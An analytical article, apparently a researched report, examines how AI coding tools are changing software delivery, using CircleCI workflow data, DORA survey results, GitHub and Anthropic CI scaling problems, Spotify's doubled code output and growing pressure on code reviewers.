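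The drop in the success rate was a clearer sign of trouble. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded in September 2025, the lowest rate in more than five years. CircleCI calculated that, for a team with five runs a day, a fall from 90% to 70% means three failures every two days instead of one. If each takes an hour to repair, the team loses an extra 250 hours a year.

That problem has eased. The success rate was back up to 76.7% by the second quarter of 2026, still well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. Confident Commit reported that, in its August sample of more than 22 million runs, workflows were finishing faster and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner.

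Delivery improved much less. The number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on the main branch. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, while the busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter. A growing queue could explain this pattern, but so could developers trying more ideas and discarding most of them, which would use some computing but leave nothing waiting.

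The 40% growth "since the first quarter" may have taken 11 months, because the first-quarter figures in CircleCI's second-quarter report are the same 1.7 and 13.4 daily runs that its annual report took from September 2025. The annual report gives those figures for all branches, but the later report gives them for the main branch alone, so the announced widening of the gap from eight times to nine may compare different things. The later rise to 10.4 doesn't depend on those figures.

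Team size doesn't explain the gap. At every size, the busiest teams ran roughly four times as many main-branch workflows as typical teams did, and the busiest teams of two to five engineers ran as many as the median team of 11 to 25.

CircleCI has a commercial interest in these results. Its annual report describes a bottleneck in testing and ends by advertising a product to remove it. The raw counts are still valuable because they were logged automatically and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they cover only CircleCI's customers and can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at those companies.

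### The computers have queues too

GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's total, according to *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026). GitHub is redesigning its systems to accept new code up to 35 times as fast. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) reports five outages in August 2026 linked to growth in Copilot and in Actions, GitHub's service for automated tests and releases. Teams that release through GitHub can't ship during an outage, however quickly they review code.

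Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. Its number of automated CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and the service that selects the relevant tests for each change needed three patches before engineers found a lasting solution (Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*). Money and engineering can solve these problems, although the solutions are expensive. It is harder to expand review capacity when only a few people understand a payment system well enough to review changes to it.

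### What DORA measures, and what changed in 2025

Google's DORA programme uses surveys to measure software delivery. Its measures cover throughput and instability, and DORA (2025) expanded them from four to five. Throughput covers the time from a commit to its release, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are themselves unplanned repairs. If the online shop makes 40 releases in a month, of which four need immediate repair and another four are unplanned repairs, it scores 10% on both instability measures.

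In 2024, DORA found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability (TechTarget's *Google DORA*). After those results, the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) suggested that the industry had been speeding up the wrong part of the process. In 2025, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still had more instability.

The two years' results can't be compared in size because DORA switched from percentages to standard deviations, which measure how much teams differ from one another. The scale on its 2025 chart goes up to only 0.2 standard deviations. An effect that large would move an average team ahead of about 58% of the others. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was "not a huge improvement" but "decidedly an improvement".

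These are correlations from surveys, so they don't show that AI caused either result. Pressure to launch products quickly might lead a company to buy AI tools, release more often and break more things. DORA's wording varies. RedMonk quotes a passage in which AI adoption is "associated with increasing instability", which the data support, but Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) also states that AI "still increases delivery instability", a causal claim that the data don't support.

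A small rise in the failure rate matters more when a team also releases more often. A team that goes from 100 releases a year with a 5% failure rate to 200 with a 6% failure rate exposes its customers to 12 failures a year instead of 5. Developers may not see the increase in their own work. In the same survey, 59% of respondents said AI had improved their code quality, which could be true of each piece of code even if the pieces fit together less well.

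Harvey expected throughput to improve before stability, since companies always feel pressure to move faster. DORA's broader explanation is that AI amplifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*). This fits the widening gap in CircleCI's data, but it is hard to disprove if people judge which organisations were well run after seeing who benefited. A proper test would rate teams' practices before they adopt AI and then follow those teams.

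DORA's May 2026 report on returns describes a "J curve", in which productivity dips for one to three months before it climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026). A company that judged its new tools after six weeks might therefore reject something useful. But a vendor can also use the curve to ask for more patience with a tool that doesn't work.

The same report recommends recording a baseline first, including how fast tests and reviews are, how long it takes to recover from incidents, and how often teams release. Viktor Farcic, one of the podcast's hosts, thinks teams can game nearly all such measures and would rather track the share of prospects who become customers. Teams can indeed split up releases, just as they can pull requests. But sales also depend on prices and advertising, so his measure would reveal little about a coding tool.

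### Spotify's doubled output

Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month as its developers used more AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, wrote in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that the pace of change had forced the company to adapt, and that sloppy AI code wasn't among the main problems.

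| What went wrong in 2026 | What Spotify changed |
|---|---|
| On 24 June, podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours | Monitoring of the whole process, more capacity, and lower priority for routine batch jobs |
| An automated upgrade passed its checks but failed in live use | Stronger safeguards, more capacity to undo changes, and a schedule that puts automated changes in the responsible team's working hours |
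| When Spotify moved traffic away from one region, others lacked room for it | Twice as much reserved capacity at the edge of its network, with essential services served first |

Only the middle row is directly about automated changes. Singer attributed the June delay to "garden variety" mistakes, including a scheduling bug that cut processing by about 10%. He linked the capacity shortage to AI only indirectly, saying that industry-wide demand for AI had made spare computers harder to get. Small faults could also build up in Spotify's mobile app even though each release looked healthy on its own, and this risk grows when releases contain more changes.

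Singer has a reason to defend the company's tools, and he didn't publish failure rates from before and after the increase, so his account is weak evidence about whether AI-written code breaks more often. It is better evidence of what a company has to rebuild when changes arrive twice as fast. Most of that work was on stages well after code review.

Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes over several years, the vast majority with no person involved. This is close to autonomous delivery at a large scale, but many of the changes were routine updates that older automation could already make. Spotify added agents for more complex changes only in the past year or so. They recently helped move its backend services to a new version of Java in three days.

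A change can pass review and tests and still not be worth having. Spotify withdraws 42% of the experiments it runs on Confidence, its system for trying out features on some users first (Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*). If that share stayed the same, a team that ran twice as many experiments would withdraw twice as many. Experiments also need users, and coding agents don't give a company more users. According to the same post, which promotes Confidence to other companies, Meta already had more ideas than it could test before AI coding tools arrived.

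### Pressure on reviewers

JetBrains, which like CircleCI sells a CI system, found the same pressure in its survey for *The State of CI/CD in 2026*. According to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026), teams that use AI reported that the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to judge. They also worried about keeping track of which changes AI had made. Pogorelec doesn't report how many teams had these complaints, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

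Nearly half of the organisations (48.8%) used AI for at least one testing or release task, such as reviewing code or diagnosing a failed build. Only 8% had made AI part of the process itself by running an AI step inside a build or test.

Senior staff seem to be doing some of the extra work. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI's output, and only 28% of respondents noticed much less friction than before AI (InfoQ). A company with ten developers for every leader can't easily shift review to its leaders, because they would run out of time.

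### Will organisations catch up?

Optimists can point to how quickly the first problems eased. CircleCI's success rate recovered nearly six points within a year, and DORA's link between AI and throughput went from negative to positive between two annual surveys. Companies can also change what review involves. On one of his projects, Farcic has agents record a video of each test, then watches the videos to choose which parts to try by hand. In *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), DORA's leader urges companies to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, expects companies like his to produce "massively more software" until consumers won't tolerate any more change (Technology Magazine's *Why Spotify Senior Engineers are Handing the Keyboard to AI*).

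In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing fast, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and institutions change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and its performance on open-ended work.

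That distinction matches the delivery data surprisingly well. Success rates and repair times have recovered, and both involve checkable work, since an agent can keep trying until a failed test passes. The typical team's flow of merged work has hardly moved, and it also depends on open-ended questions, such as whether a feature should exist or whether a design will cause trouble in two years. Better models could help with those judgements too, but a company would still have to decide to trust the models and change its approval rules.

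The small, fast teams in CircleCI's data show that organisations can adapt without a large budget, but not that the typical company will do so soon. For now, the evidence favours Kapoor and his colleagues on the pace of adaptation, at least for the median team. If most organisations are catching up, CircleCI's future reports should show the median main-branch workflow running clearly more than 1.7 times a day by the end of 2027, without another fall in the success rate.
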